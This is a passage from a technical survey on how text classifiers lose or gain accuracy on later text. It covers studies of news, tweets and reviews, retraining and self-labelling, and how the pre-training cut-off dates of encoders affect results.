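Retraining can help even when a classifier's score has not deteriorated. The 2018 classifier improves from 80 in 2019 to 82 in 2021 because the 2021 texts are easier, but retraining would add another six points. A developer who watched only the 2018 classifier's score would see no reason to retrain. Whether the score appears to deteriorate also depends on the starting year, since the same classifier scores four points lower in 2021 than in 2018.

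A random split hides these drops because it mixes the four years before dividing them, so the training set contains texts from every year in the test set. It produces a single score, probably near 86, the average of the diagonal. A developer who saw only that score would not know that the 2018 classifier had fallen to 76 two years later. With news, a random split also tends to put reports of the same event in both the training and test sets.

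For a fair comparison, every training year needs the same number of texts. Otherwise the classifier trained on the newest texts may score highest only because it had more examples. The mix of labels also matters. *Building for Tomorrow* (Alkhalifa, Kochkina and Zubiaga, 2022) kept it the same in every year, which isolates changes in the language. *ParsHate* (Bokaei, Magdy and Webber, 2026), a collection of Persian tweets for detecting hate speech, has 1,000 tweets from each year between 2013 and 2022, but the share of hateful ones varies. This is closer to real use, but a lower score may then only mean that hate speech has become rarer.

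### Deterioration on some tasks but not others

Agarwal and Nenkova (2021), in *Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks*, drew the distinction between deterioration and adaptation and reported grids of scores for four English tasks. Two are text classification tasks: assigning New York Times articles to one of eight sections, and separating positive Amazon reviews from the rest. The other two label individual words, restoring capital letters in New York Times sentences and finding the names of people, places and organisations in tweets. The tweets are grouped into one-year periods and the other data into three-year periods. These are the F1 scores for RoBERTa.

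| Task | Years covered | Oldest classifier, next period | Oldest classifier, last period | Newest classifier, last period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper sections | 1987–2004 | 84.2 | 78.2 | 86.6 |
| Amazon reviews | 2001–2018 | 69.9 | 73.9 | 78.9 |
| Capital letters | 1987–2004 | 97.5 | 94.4 | 95.6 |
| Names in tweets | 2014–2019 | 67.5 | 77.8 | 80.0 |

The newspaper classifier lost six points, while the review classifier gained four over a similar span. Retraining the review classifier added another five. Across all the results, RoBERTa's decline was statistically significant only for newspaper sections, but the gain from retraining, compared with the oldest classifier, was significant on all four tasks.

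The rise in scores on tweets shows how much results can depend on the difficulty of a single test year. All four classifiers tested on both 2018 and 2019 tweets scored about ten points higher on those from 2019. Agarwal and Nenkova point out that Twitter raised its character limit in late 2017, which made later tweets longer and richer in names. But scores were no better on 2018 tweets than on 2017 tweets, so longer tweets can't be the whole explanation.

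The loss on newspaper sections also came from outdated labelled examples rather than an outdated encoder, because RoBERTa's pre-training text runs to 2019, long after the last of these articles. Pre-training reduced the loss. An older type of network trained only on the labelled articles fell from 59.7 to 48.0, almost twice as far as RoBERTa. A smaller, distilled version of RoBERTa lost 7.6 points, slightly more than the full model.

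Agarwal and Nenkova chose tasks in which the correct label shouldn't depend on the date, but this may not hold for newspaper sections. Two of the eight sections are "Business" and "Financial", and a change in how the newspaper filed its stories could have moved similar articles from one to the other. Their measure of deterioration also starts with the first period after training, so it doesn't count any drop between the training period and that one.

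### Recognising publishers, frames and parties

In *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment*, Luu, Khashabi and colleagues (2021) did include tests on text from the classifiers' own training period, and they found larger losses. They mostly used GPT-2, a generative model from 2019, with an output layer to predict the labels. BERT and RoBERTa showed similar patterns in preliminary tests.

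One of their news tasks was to tell whether an article came from Fox News, the New York Times or the Washington Post. Another was to identify which of 15 frames an article used, where a frame is the main angle from which the article presents its subject. The table also includes two non-news tasks for comparison. All scores are macro-F1.

| Task | Early and late period | Old classifier, early text | Old classifier, late text | New classifier, late text |
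|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher | 2009–10, 2015–16 | 94.1 | 52.4 | 88.2 |
| Frame | 2009–10, 2015–16 | 27.0 | 26.0 | 33.4 |
| Party of a tweeting politician | 2015, 2020 | 91.4 | 48.4 | 78.0 |
| Stars in a Yelp review | 2014, 2019 | 58.6 | 58.3 | 58.3 |

The publisher classifier lost nearly 42 points in six years. Each label names an article's publisher, so its meaning had not changed, and neither had the class prior, since all three publishers had equal shares of the articles. The features that the classifier used to recognise each publisher, perhaps bylines, recurring phrases or favourite subjects, must have changed. A fake-news detector that relies on publishers' style could fail in the same way.

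The party classifier's loss is harder to interpret because Republican tweets outnumbered Democratic ones by more than two to one in 2015, and by 2020 the ratio had reversed. The mix of frames also shifted, which may account for some of the 7.4 points that the frame classifier gained from retraining. Before retraining, it had lost only one point.

To compare tasks, Luu and colleagues calculated an average loss per year of distance between training and test text. For each test period, they fitted a straight line to the losses of classifiers trained at different distances from it. For publishers on the 2015–16 articles, for instance, the loss at a distance of six years is 88.2 − 52.4 = 35.8 points, or about six points a year. Averaged over all test periods, the rate was 5.5 points a year for publishers, 1.0 for frames, 7.7 for parties and 0.3 for Yelp reviews.

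Because the test period is fixed, this is an adaptation gain in the terms used above, although Luu and colleagues call it temporal degradation. Fixing the test period is reasonable because comparing classifiers on the same texts removes differences in difficulty between years. However, it means their rates measure something different from Agarwal and Nenkova's deterioration scores.

### Predicting decay from vocabulary

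A developer with labels from only one year can't test a classifier on later years. Alkhalifa and colleagues therefore looked for signs in the words that a classifier would do worse on later text. They checked these signs on three collections with labels from several years: tweets from 2014 to 2019 for or against gender equality, general tweets from 2013 to 2020 labelled positive or negative, and Amazon book reviews from 2000 to 2018 with either one or five stars.

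Scores fell most for the gender-equality classifiers. Even with BERT, the best encoder on that collection, scores were more than 10% lower on tweets from five years after the training year and more than 15% lower on tweets from five years before it. Scores fell modestly on the general tweets. On book reviews, scores on later years were stable and sometimes rose.

The five-year figures are less certain than the others because the collection runs from 2014 to 2019, which gives only one pair of years that far apart in each direction. The labels for gender equality also came from hashtags, so if different people began to use a hashtag, or used it ironically, the labels would have changed along with the language.

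The vocabularies suggest why the collections differ. Few words entered or left the book reviews from one year to the next, and their vocabulary shrank over time, so later reviews contained fewer surprises. Alkhalifa and colleagues measured this with a familiarity score:

familiarity = (words in both the training and the test texts) / (words in the test texts only)

Familiarity is the number of different words in the test texts that also occur in the training texts, divided by the number that don't. It can be calculated without labels. If the test texts contain 10,000 different words and 8,000 of them also occur in the training texts, familiarity is 8,000/2,000, or 4. If only 6,000 do, it drops to 1.5.

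Familiarity had a correlation of 0.54 with classifier performance on gender equality, 0.49 on general tweets and 0.58 on book reviews. The Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared words by the number of words in either set, correlated more strongly on two of the collections (0.73 and 0.66) but more weakly on general tweets (0.29). Alkhalifa and colleagues prefer familiarity because it was more consistent. But familiarity accounts for only a quarter to a third of the variation in scores, so it can flag a year for closer study but is too imprecise to replace a test on labelled texts. It also treats all new words alike, although a new celebrity's name may affect one classifier a lot and another not at all.

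### Names and events

Ushio and Camacho-Collados (2024), in *A Systematic Analysis on the Temporal Generalization of Language Models*, attribute much of the decay to names and events. They fine-tuned two versions of each of ten encoders on five Twitter tasks. They trained one version only on tweets from before the test period and the other on the same number of tweets, including some from the test period. The performance loss is the difference between the two versions on the same test tweets, so it also measures adaptation rather than deterioration.

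| Task | Training tweets up to | Test tweets | Average loss, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 3 March 2015 | 4–14 March 2015 | 4.5 |
| Finding names | August 2020 | September 2020 – August 2021 | 2.4 |
| Matching a name to a definition | August 2021 | August – November 2021 | 1.7 |
| Topic | August 2020 | September 2020 – August 2021 | 0.8 |
| Sentiment | December 2016 | January 2018 – January 2019 | −0.1 |

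Elapsed time explains very little of the difference in losses between these classifiers. The sentiment classifiers had the longest gap, at least a year, and lost nothing. The hate speech classifiers lost the most on tweets that began the day after their training data ended and covered only eleven days.

Names and events help explain why later text is harder for classifiers in some tasks than in others. "I think I'm in love" is as positive in 2018 as it was in 2014, but to decide whether a name in a tweet refers to a person or a television character, a classifier may need information about a series that started last month. Ushio and Camacho-Collados looked for test tweets that classifiers got wrong when trained without tweets from the test period and right when trained with them. This happened in all 30 runs for 44 tweets in the name-matching task and 15 in the hate speech task. Their name-matching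 examples concern two series on air in 2021, and their hate speech examples concern contestants on the Australian cooking show *My Kitchen Rules*.

This also casts some doubt on the hate speech figure. A classifier trained on other tweets from the same eleven days may have learned a shortcut by picking up which contestants were attracting abuse at the time. The two training sets also had different shares of hateful tweets. When Ushio and Camacho-Collados made the shares equal, the average relative gain from including tweets from the test period fell from 5.2% to 3.1%. However, they did this by discarding training tweets, and the smaller training set may have lowered the second figure.

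### The fastest to decay can still be the best

If some classifiers hold up better over time than others, a steadier one may be a better choice than a more accurate one. Holzinger and Colletti tested this on Amazon reviews from 2014 to 2023. They compared frozen encoders, in which only an output layer is trained, with small networks that take RoBERTa's vectors as input. Each model was trained on all reviews up to a cut-off date and then predicted the star ratings of later ones. They measured error as the average squared difference between predicted and actual stars, with every rating level counting equally.

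| Model | Error in its own period | Error on later reviews | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small recurrent network | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| Small transformer | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.09 |
| Frozen DeBERTa V3 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.04 |
| Frozen ModernBERT | 1.02 | 1.09 | 0.06 |

The recurrent network, an older design that processes tokens one after another, started with the lowest error but had one of the largest increases. Frozen DeBERTa was the steadiest of the 19 models. Holzinger and Colletti conclude that the model with the best score at training time is often the least robust later, and they found the same pattern in a century of school yearbook portraits.

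A model that loses more accuracy over time can still be more accurate on later text. The small transformer decayed twice as fast as DeBERTa but still had the lowest error of any model on later reviews. On the portraits, the network that was most accurate on later years reached 79.0% after losing 13.7 points, while the one that lost the least, 7.1 points, reached only 62.3%. The ranking did change among models trained only on reviews from the first half of 2014, which had the least training data. The recurrent networks in that group ended up behind simpler ones that ignore word order.

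A third task, assigning research papers to subject categories, didn't follow the pattern. Most models lost about three points of ROC-AUC. Two frozen encoders, DeBERTa and ELECTRA, lost the most (6.5 and 7.3 points), so freezing an encoder doesn't guarantee stable performance on later text.

The expected score on later text matters more than the rate of decline when choosing a classifier. Holzinger and Colletti's results are fairly consistent with Alkhalifa and colleagues' finding that the best classifier in the training year usually remained the best in other years. Neither result rules out the reversal on ISOT's topic split, where the stronger model did far worse, because that split changed much more than just the date. Holzinger and Colletti didn't fine-tune any encoder, so their results are only indirect evidence about the usual kind of transformer text classifier.

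### Fake news from later years

*Cross-Temporal Generalization of IndoBERT for Indonesian Hoax News Classification* (Riadi, Indriani and colleagues, 2025) tested an Indonesian version of BERT fine-tuned on news from 2018 to 2023. Its accuracy was between 99.67% and 99.89% on articles from a similar period and between 95.45% and 95.87% on articles from 2025. The error rate therefore rose from at most 0.33% to at least 4.13%, more than twelve times as high. Most of the errors were hoaxes that the classifier labelled as real.

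Accuracy that close to 100% is a reason to suspect that the classifier relies on a shortcut, as the audits of ISOT showed. If real and fake articles in this collection differ in an obvious way, such as source or format, the 2025 score may be high mainly because that difference persisted. The score would then be weak evidence of how well the classifier handles new false claims.

Stepanova and Ross (2023), in *Temporal Generalizability in Multimodal Misinformation Detection*, separated the effect of the class prior from that of the content. Their classifier used the title and image of each post in Fakeddit, a collection of posts from 22 Reddit communities. Macro-F1 was 0.85 with a random split and 0.78 when the test posts were the most recent. They then trained a classifier on posts up to May 2017 and tested it on five later periods.

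| Test period | Share of fake posts | Accuracy | Accuracy with class balance fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2017 – April 2018 | 76% | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| May – September 2018 | 73% | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| September 2018 – February 2019 | 41% | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| February – July 2019 | 37% | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| July – November 2019 | 31% | 0.40 | 0.42 |

Accuracy fell by 42 points in total, but by only 18 when every test set had the same class balance. The starting accuracy of 0.82 was inflated because three-quarters of the examples in that test set were fake, and the classifier did much worse on a test set with a fixed balance.

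Stepanova and Ross infer that such a classifier would need retraining about once a year. But almost three-quarters of the drop in scores comes between the second and third periods, when the share of fake posts falls from 73% to 41% and the number of posts falls by two-thirds. Language and topics rarely change that abruptly, so a change in which communities supplied the posts seems a more likely cause. If so, the table can't be used to work out how often to retrain.

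### Why the results differ

How quickly a classifier's performance falls on later text depends most on the task. In two of the tasks Luu and colleagues tested, both using tweets from roughly the same years, classifiers lost 7.7 points per year when identifying a politician's party and 1.0 when deciding whether a name refers to a person, an organisation or a location. These results do not support a general claim about how quickly Twitter classifiers lose performance.

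The relevant features are more likely to change over a longer time span, but the rate of change varies. The chronological split of ISOT was nearly harmless because Reuters's style had barely changed. The publisher classifier trained on articles from 2009 and 2010 went out of date over six years, while the hate speech classifiers did so within days because a television programme dominated the test period.

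Results on later news also depend on whether the same publishers appear in every period. They did in misinfo-general, where unfamiliar years lowered scores much less than unfamiliar kinds of publisher. A classifier can keep relying on the publishers' style as long as the publishers stay the same. A detector in real use will also encounter websites that didn't exist when it was trained, so a chronological test with a fixed list of publishers probably underestimates how much its scores will fall.

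Some of the disagreement comes only from differences in measurement. Comparing an old classifier with a retrained one often shows an effect where following the old classifier alone shows none. On frames, for example, the effect is 7.4 points by the first measure and 1.0 by the second. Letting the class balance vary can more than double the apparent loss, as it did on Fakeddit. Agarwal and Nenkova found that using texts from the test year to select the best version of a classifier can exaggerate the gain from retraining. Those texts also wouldn't be available in practice.

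### Retraining and self-labelling

Training on new labelled examples is the most reliable remedy in these studies. On articles from 2015 and 2016, it raised the score for recognising publishers from 52.4 to 88.2. Luu and colleagues also tried continuing GPT-2's pre-training on unlabelled news from those two years and then fine-tuning it on the old labels. This method needs no new labels, but it brought the score only to 53.5.

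However, replacing the old examples makes the classifier worse on older articles. The classifier trained on the newer articles scored 71.3 on articles from 2009 and 2010, compared with 94.1 for the one trained on the older articles. Anyone who needs labels for an archive that covers both periods should train on examples from both. Luu and colleagues expect this to work well, but they kept the periods separate so that every classifier had the same amount of data.

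Agarwal and Nenkova tested self-labelling, which needs no new human labels. They trained a classifier on the oldest period and used it to label texts from a newer one. They trained a second classifier on both the human-labelled old texts and the machine-labelled new texts. The table shows the second classifier's average gain in F1 points over a classifier trained only on the oldest period.

| Encoder and source of new labels | Names in tweets | Amazon reviews | Newspaper sections |
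|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, human labels | 1.1 | 4.7 | 9.4 |
| BERT, self-labelling | 2.3 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| RoBERTa, human labels | 1.4 | 2.5 | 5.8 |
| RoBERTa, self-labelling | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.0 |

Self-labelling helped in every case and requires only computing time. On newspaper sections, however, where performance deteriorated most, it achieved less than a fifth of the gain from human labels. This is probably because the second classifier is trained on the first one's labels, including the wrong ones. If the first classifier assigns stories about a new kind of company to the wrong section, the second learns to do the same.

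On names in tweets, self-labelling did better than human labels, but in that comparison it also had more training data. The self-labelled set included both old and new tweets, while the human-labelled set had only the new ones, and each year has just 2,000 tweets. With human labels for both the old and new tweets, the classifier did better than with self-labelling. Adding machine labels for all the years in between made no further difference.

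## Comparisons of older and newer pre-trained models

People who retrain a classifier on recent labels usually keep an old encoder. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) estimate in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* that variants of BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and T5, all pre-trained before 2020, made up about 58% of model downloads from Hugging Face in April 2023. Most tests on later text can't measure how much an old encoder hurts performance, because they change the date of the labels but keep the encoder the same.

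Let S(p, f, e) be the score of a classifier whose pre-training text ends in year p, whose labelled examples come from year f, and whose test texts come from year e. The temporal adaptation gain compares different values of f. To measure the cost of an old encoder, f and e have to stay fixed while p changes:

cost of an old encoder = S(p′, f, e) − S(p, f, e), where p′ is more recent than p

The older and newer encoders should differ only in the date of their pre-training text. This is expensive because it requires pre-training the same model several times.

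### How an encoder goes out of date

A pre-trained model's vocabulary ages. BERT's vocabulary dates from 2018 and has no token for "Kavanaugh", the surname of a judge who joined the US Supreme Court that October, so BERT splits the name into pieces, ending with "ugh". Röttger and Pierrehumbert (2021), in *Temporal Adaptation of BERT and Performance on Downstream Document Classification*, tracked "ugh" in monthly samples of 5,000 political comments from Reddit. No name in the 2017 samples contained it. It appeared in 107 comments in September 2018 and 67 in October, but after December it never appeared more than nine times in a month.

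BERT splits the name "Kavanaugh" into pieces, and the vector for one of them, "ugh", holds no information about judges. An encoder can still learn what the pieces together refer to, but only if its training text mentions Kavanaugh often enough. When Röttger and Pierrehumbert continued BERT's pre-training on news comments from October 2018, its predictions of "ugh" improved more than those of almost any other piece of a name, although the vocabulary stayed the same. Predictions of a piece of "2019-nCov", an early name for the coronavirus, improved similarly for February 2020. The lack of text about a new name is therefore probably a bigger problem than the way the name is split.

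An old vocabulary doesn't seem to make recent text harder to split into tokens in general. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) ran GPT-2's 2019 tokenizer on three large collections of web text from 2013 onwards. The tokenizer was more efficient on later text. The difficulty is concentrated in a small number of new words.

The way a vocabulary splits numbers can also reveal a text's date. *Point-in-Time Encoders for Earnings Calls* (Brini, 2026) fitted a vocabulary to company earnings calls held up to 2010. If that vocabulary allowed tokens of several digits, 2008 and 2015 would each be one token but 2019 and 2024 would each be two, so a model could estimate a text's date from how its years were split. Brini made every digit a separate token to prevent this.

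Other words keep their token but gain a new use. "Moscow" was already in BERT's vocabulary, but in August 2019 Reddit users were using "Moscow Mitch" as a nickname for the Republican Senate leader Mitch McConnell. The neighbouring words may be enough for an encoder to distinguish this use from references to the Russian capital, but it did not learn in pre-training to connect the phrase with the US Senate.

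Encoders also associate names with the words that appeared near them before the pre-training cut-off. In text from 2017, Rex Tillerson is the US secretary of state. Donald Trump fired him in March 2018. An encoder with an earlier cut-off still associates his name with the State Department, much as it associates "Merkel" with "chancellor".

Names account for a large share of the effect. Röttger and Pierrehumbert compared BERT models adapted to the month of the test comments with one adapted to comments from all months. Pieces of proper nouns made up 4.8% of the hidden tokens but contributed 37% of the improvement in prediction. Proper and common nouns together contributed 67%. A classifier whose label depends on who is in the news should therefore lose more accuracy with an old encoder than one that detects praise or complaint.

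### Renewing CamemBERT

The obvious way to test this is to replace an old encoder with a new one and compare the results. CamemBERT, a French encoder from 2019, still had more than four million downloads a month in 2024. Its pre-training text contained nothing about COVID-19, one reason Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2024) gave in *CamemBERT 2.0* for building two successors. CamemBERTv2 keeps the original's RoBERTa-based design, while CamemBERTav2 succeeds CamemBERTa and uses the DeBERTaV3 design.

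| Task | CamemBERT → v2 | CamemBERTa → av2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of Amazon reviews, accuracy | 94.6 → 95.1 | 94.9 → 95.6 |
| Whether two sentences mean the same, accuracy | 91.4 → 92.0 | 91.7 → 93.1 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy | 82.0 → 81.8 | 82.0 → 84.8 |
| Finding names in a general collection, F1 | 90.0 → 92.0 | 90.3 → 93.4 |
| Finding medical terms, F1 | 71.0 → 72.8 | 71.9 → 74.0 |
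| Finding names in texts on radicalisation, F1 | 84.2 → 87.5 | 87.4 → 89.5 |

Antoun and colleagues write that the new models vastly outperform the old ones. But classification gains with the RoBERTa design are below one point, and one score fell slightly. The gains in finding names and terms are larger.

Recent text probably doesn't explain much of the newer models' gain. They were trained on 275 billion tokens, against 32 billion for the older ones. They also have a new vocabulary and accept longer inputs, and their corpus includes scientific papers and theses, which probably helped with the medical terms. No test separates old texts from recent ones. The general named-entity dataset is a 2008 version, so its texts predate both generations of encoder, and knowledge of events after 2019 can't explain the gain on it.

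Le Breton and colleagues found a similar result in English. They pre-trained ten models in full, changing a few settings at a time to get from a BERT-like model to NeoBERT. Replacing Wikipedia and books with a large web crawl raised the average score on GLUE, a benchmark from 2018, by 3.6%. Enlarging the model from 120 million to 250 million weights raised it by 2.9%, and switching to the vocabulary of the generative model LLaMA lowered it by 2.1%. GLUE is older than most of the crawl, so the crawl's greater size and variety must have mattered more than its date.

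Architecture also affects accuracy, even among models pre-trained on text of the same age. In *ModernBERT or DeBERTaV3?*, Antoun, Sagot and Seddah (2025) pre-trained a French ModernBERT on the same corpus as the two new CamemBERT models, which use the RoBERTa and DeBERTaV3 designs. On the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy was 81.8% with RoBERTa, 83.3% with ModernBERT, the newest design, and 84.8% with DeBERTaV3.

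If a developer replaces BERT with ModernBERT and gains three points on this year's news, any of these differences could be the reason. Testing both encoders on old news as well would help narrow down the cause. If ModernBERT led by three points on both old and recent articles, that would suggest it is better overall. If it led by one point on old articles and three on recent ones, that would be some evidence that BERT's age matters, as long as each test uses labelled examples from its own period.

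### One recipe at four cut-offs

A cleaner design keeps the architecture and training recipe the same and changes only the cut-off date of the pre-training data. Longpre and colleagues trained four generative models on web pages that Common Crawl, a public web archive, had collected up to 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022. Each model has 1.5 billion weights and was trained on the same number of tokens, about 185 billion, with the same vocabulary. During fine-tuning, each input token could attend to the tokens on both sides of it, as in an encoder.

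For each of five tasks from Luu and colleagues, they fine-tuned each model on labelled examples from each period in turn and tested it on every period. This gives a score for every combination of p, f and e. The table shows the average number of points lost for each year of distance from the test text.

| Task | Distance of the labels | Distance of the pre-training text | The same, for a model with 20 million weights |
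|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher of an article | 5.63 | 0.59 | 0.02 |
| Summary of an article | 2.91 | 0.73 | −0.31 |
| Party of a tweeting politician | 4.93 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Type of name in a tweet | 0.53 | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| Venue of a research paper | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Average | 2.84 | 0.41 | 0.08 |

In the large model, a year's difference in the labels lowers performance about seven times as much as a year's difference in the pre-training text. But the loss from older pre-training text remains even when the labels are up to date, and Longpre and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning doesn't overcome it. We can check this conclusion against their detailed scores. The next table shows accuracy in recognising politicians' parties from tweets written in 2021.

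| Pre-training text up to | Labels from 2009–13 | Labels from 2014–15 | Labels from 2016–17 | Labels from 2018–19 | Labels from 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 67.2 | 66.4 | 69.3 | 79.9 | 91.9 |
| 2016 | 67.5 | 67.9 | 69.2 | 81.5 | 93.7 |
| 2019 | 68.4 | 67.9 | 68.3 | 81.4 | 93.7 |
| 2022 | 69.0 | 68.8 | 69.6 | 83.0 | 93.8 |

After fine-tuning on labels from 2020–21, the model with the 2013 pre-training cut-off still scored 1.9 points lower than the one with the 2022 cut-off. Newer labels made a larger difference than newer pre-training text, as replacing labels from 2018–19 with labels from 2020–21 raised the score of the oldest model by 12.0 points and that of the newest by 10.8. On tweets from 2020, the four models scored within half a point of each other after fine-tuning on recent labels.

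This task may understate the importance of the encoder. All four models labelled 100.0% of the tweets from 2012 and 2013 correctly after fine-tuning on tweets from 2009 to 2013. As with the podcast descriptions, a score that high suggests that the models relied on a shortcut, perhaps duplicate tweets or the habits of individual accounts. A classifier that relies on such cues gains little from the encoder's knowledge of the world.

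The news figures have a different weakness, which is that few of them test a model older than the article. The test articles date from 2010 to 2016 and the cut-offs from 2013 to 2022, so the model is older in only two of the 16 combinations of cut-off and test year. The loss of 0.59 points a year for publishers therefore mostly measures the effect of pre-training on text newer than the articles. On articles from 2016, with labels from 2016, accuracy was 87.6% for the 2013 cut-off, 89.6% for 2016, 84.8% for 2019 and 86.1% for 2022. The 2013 model was two points less accurate than the 2016 model, and the two newer models were less accurate still.

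Web crawls from different years also differ in quality and coverage. Longpre and colleagues measured lower text quality in later crawls. Thomas and colleagues report that when Common Crawl widened its search in 2017, the number of websites doubled in one of their collections and tripled in two others. Some of the apparent ageing may come from such changes in coverage.

It's hard to say how large the loss would be for BERT, because its size falls between the large model, where the effect was clear, and the small one, where it wasn't. Longpre and colleagues suggest that small models may lack the capacity to use subtle information about time. But a real encoder from 2018 also has a vocabulary from 2018, which could cause a further loss that their design excludes.

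### Distance and direction

Across the five tasks, Longpre and colleagues found that scores fell more steeply when the test text was newer than the pre-training text than when it was older. Thomas and colleagues found the same asymmetry with many more cut-offs. They trained a separate model with 411 million weights on each year of their three web collections, the longest of which runs from 2013 to 2025, and always used about 8.2 billion tokens. If L(s, t) is the loss on text from year t of a model trained on text from year s, the excess loss is

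ΔL(s, t) = L(s, t) − L(t, t)

The loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token. Subtracting L(t, t) corrects for some years' text being harder to predict, as an adaptation gain does. In all three collections, the excess loss was smallest for neighbouring years and rose smoothly as the years got further apart. It rose faster when the model was older than the text than when it was newer.

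This is strong evidence that web text changes steadily and that models' predictions of it get worse as it changes. It is much weaker evidence about how well models predict labels, because a model can get worse at predicting the names in an article and still recognise that the article is about sport.

### Continued pre-training on recent text

Researchers have tried to update old encoders, rather than replace them, by continuing their pre-training on recent unlabelled text. Röttger and Pierrehumbert tested this with BERT on Reddit comments from March 2017 to February 2020. For each of the 36 months, they had a million unlabelled comments from two news forums and 25,000 labelled comments from five political forums. The classifier had to decide which of the five forums a comment came from.

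They measured prediction with pseudo-perplexity, the exponential of the average loss on hidden tokens. Lower is better, and a value of 8 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Continuing the pre-training on a million comments from all 36 months lowered pseudo-perplexity from 19.5 to 8.4. Using a million comments from the month of the test instead lowered it by a further 1%. A model adapted to April 2017 did 5.7% worse than the mixed-date model on comments from December 2019, while a model adapted to December 2019 did only 2.0% worse than the mixed-date model on comments from April 2017.

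The mixed-date comments improved classification most when labels were scarce. They raised macro-F1 from 34.2 to 37.8 with 1,000 labelled comments, but only from 43.2 to 44.0 with 20,000. Using unlabelled comments from the test month instead brought no clear further gain, whereas using labelled comments from that month did help. Röttger and Pierrehumbert explain that the encoder had learned words tied to events, which didn't help to tell the forums apart. For example, people in all the political forums were presumably discussing Kavanaugh in the autumn of 2018.

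*TimeLMs* (Loureiro, Barbieri and colleagues, 2022) continued RoBERTa's pre-training on 90 million tweets up to the end of 2019, then updated the model every three months with 4.2 million new tweets. Without updates, pseudo-perplexity on newer tweets rose by almost 10% in a year. The model from the first quarter of 2020 had a pseudo-perplexity of 4.52 on tweets from that quarter and 5.14 on tweets from the end of 2021. The fully updated model scored 4.46 on the later tweets.

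The classification tests can't show whether training on newer tweets helps with later ones, because all the test tweets date from 2018 or earlier. The model trained on tweets up to 2021 averaged 66.2 across the seven tasks, and the one trained on tweets up to 2019 averaged 63.8. The difference comes from irony detection, where they scored 64.5 and 48.0. Their averages on the other six tasks are nearly equal, at about 66.4 and 66.5, so the updates didn't make the encoder worse on old tweets.

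Ushio and Camacho-Collados found that a more recent pre-training corpus did not remove the loss in performance on later tweets. Luu and colleagues trained GPT-2 on extra news, which improved its recognition of publishers by only about one point. POLITICS outperformed the newer DeBERTa V3 on unfamiliar datasets, but its training involved more than extra political news.

More recent work mostly concerns generative models. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) further trained six models with one to eight billion weights on educational web pages collected after each model's cut-off, then tested them on questions drawn from daily news. On events after the cut-off, macro-F1 rose by 0.043 on average. It rose for five of the six models, including by 0.09 for OLMo2-7B, and fell slightly for the smallest Llama model.

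Macro-F1 also rose by 0.027 on events before the cut-off, which Öncel and colleagues attribute to the crawler revisiting old pages. This means that only about 0.016 of the average gain was specific to later events, roughly the size of the changes they saw when they trained two of the models a second time. They also report each model's results at the best of several learning rates, which may inflate both figures. But the advantage of the updated models grew as the events became more recent, so they seem to have learned something new.

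Average scores don't show how many individual answers change. On true-or-false questions about later events, OLMo2-7B went from a wrong answer to a right one on 25.3% of the questions and from right to wrong on 13.1%. Updating the encoder behind a working classifier is likely to have a similar effect, with some correct labels becoming wrong even if the overall score improves.

To find out which text to use for an update, Thomas and colleagues continued training their models on a small amount of medical or scientific text from different years. Text from the current year always worked better than text that was five years old. The most recent year was the best choice in every comparison for medicine, but in only 12 of 18 for scientific papers. They also fine-tuned a Llama model to classify software flaws by cause. For the same number of labelled examples, taking them all from the latest year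 instead of from all earlier years raised accuracy on the next year's flaws by 2.6 points on average.

### When the model is newer than the text

An encoder can also be too new for a fair test. Suppose a developer tests a fake-news detector on claims from 2020, using an encoder pre-trained on text up to 2023. That text may include fact-checks of the same claims. If so, the detector would do well partly because its encoder was trained on those fact-checks, which won't exist yet for new claims.

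A comparison of pre-trained models can mislead if one model's pre-training data contained the test labels. The irony task in the tests by Loureiro and colleagues uses tweets from 2014 and 2015 whose labels came from the hashtag "#irony". BERTweet, an encoder pre-trained on tweets from 2013 to 2019, scored 82.1 on it, while the best updated model scored 64.5. Loureiro and colleagues point out that BERTweet was the only model pre-trained on tweets from that period, so its training data may have included the hashtags.

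Finance researchers have most closely studied the problem of models knowing about later events, because a forecast that uses such knowledge is worthless. *The Information Content of News Embeddings* (He, 2026) compares stock-return forecasts made from two frozen models' vectors for Dow Jones headlines. RoBERTa's training text ends in 2019 and Llama-2's in September 2022. Llama-2 gave better forecasts, mainly because of the parts of its vectors that reflect which company a headline is about and what earlier news said about it. That advantage had largely disappeared by Llama-2's cut-off and didn't return. It should have lasted if Llama-2 were simply better at describing companies. A calculation in the paper shows that memory of later events could produce this pattern.

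Most of the next-day forecasts' success came from the kind of event, such as an analyst's downgrade, and this was still true with a model whose pre-training text ended before the first headline. These were forecasts of returns, not labels, but the result suggests that topic classifiers are less at risk, because a topic label also depends on what an article describes. The risk is probably greatest for classifiers that predict whether a claim turned out to be true or a politician turned out to be corrupt, because a newer encoder may have read about the outcome.

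Brini measured the effect with small encoders built on the ModernBERT design, with training cut-offs in every year from 2010 to 2024. The encoders were tested on retrieval rather than classification, and had to find the executive's answer to an analyst's question from an earnings call. In one series, Brini produced each encoder by training the previous one on another year of calls. Encoders trained on calls from the test year found the answers more often than the encoder available at the time.

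Longer training could have caused the gain, so Brini also trained encoders for the same number of extra tokens on calls they had already read. These encoders did not improve in the same way, which suggests that the later text caused the gain. However, each encoder was also fine-tuned on questions and answers up to its own cut-off, so the pre-training and fine-tuning cut-offs changed together.

In a second series, Brini trained each encoder from scratch on 1.2 billion tokens, and a later cut-off brought no net gain. The fixed token budget may be the reason. It covered all the calls available to the 2010 encoder about four times, but less than half of those available to the 2024 encoder, which therefore trained on less text from any one year. In both series, later encoders were no better at forecasting returns. Whether an encoder benefits from later text therefore depends on both the task and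 how it was trained.

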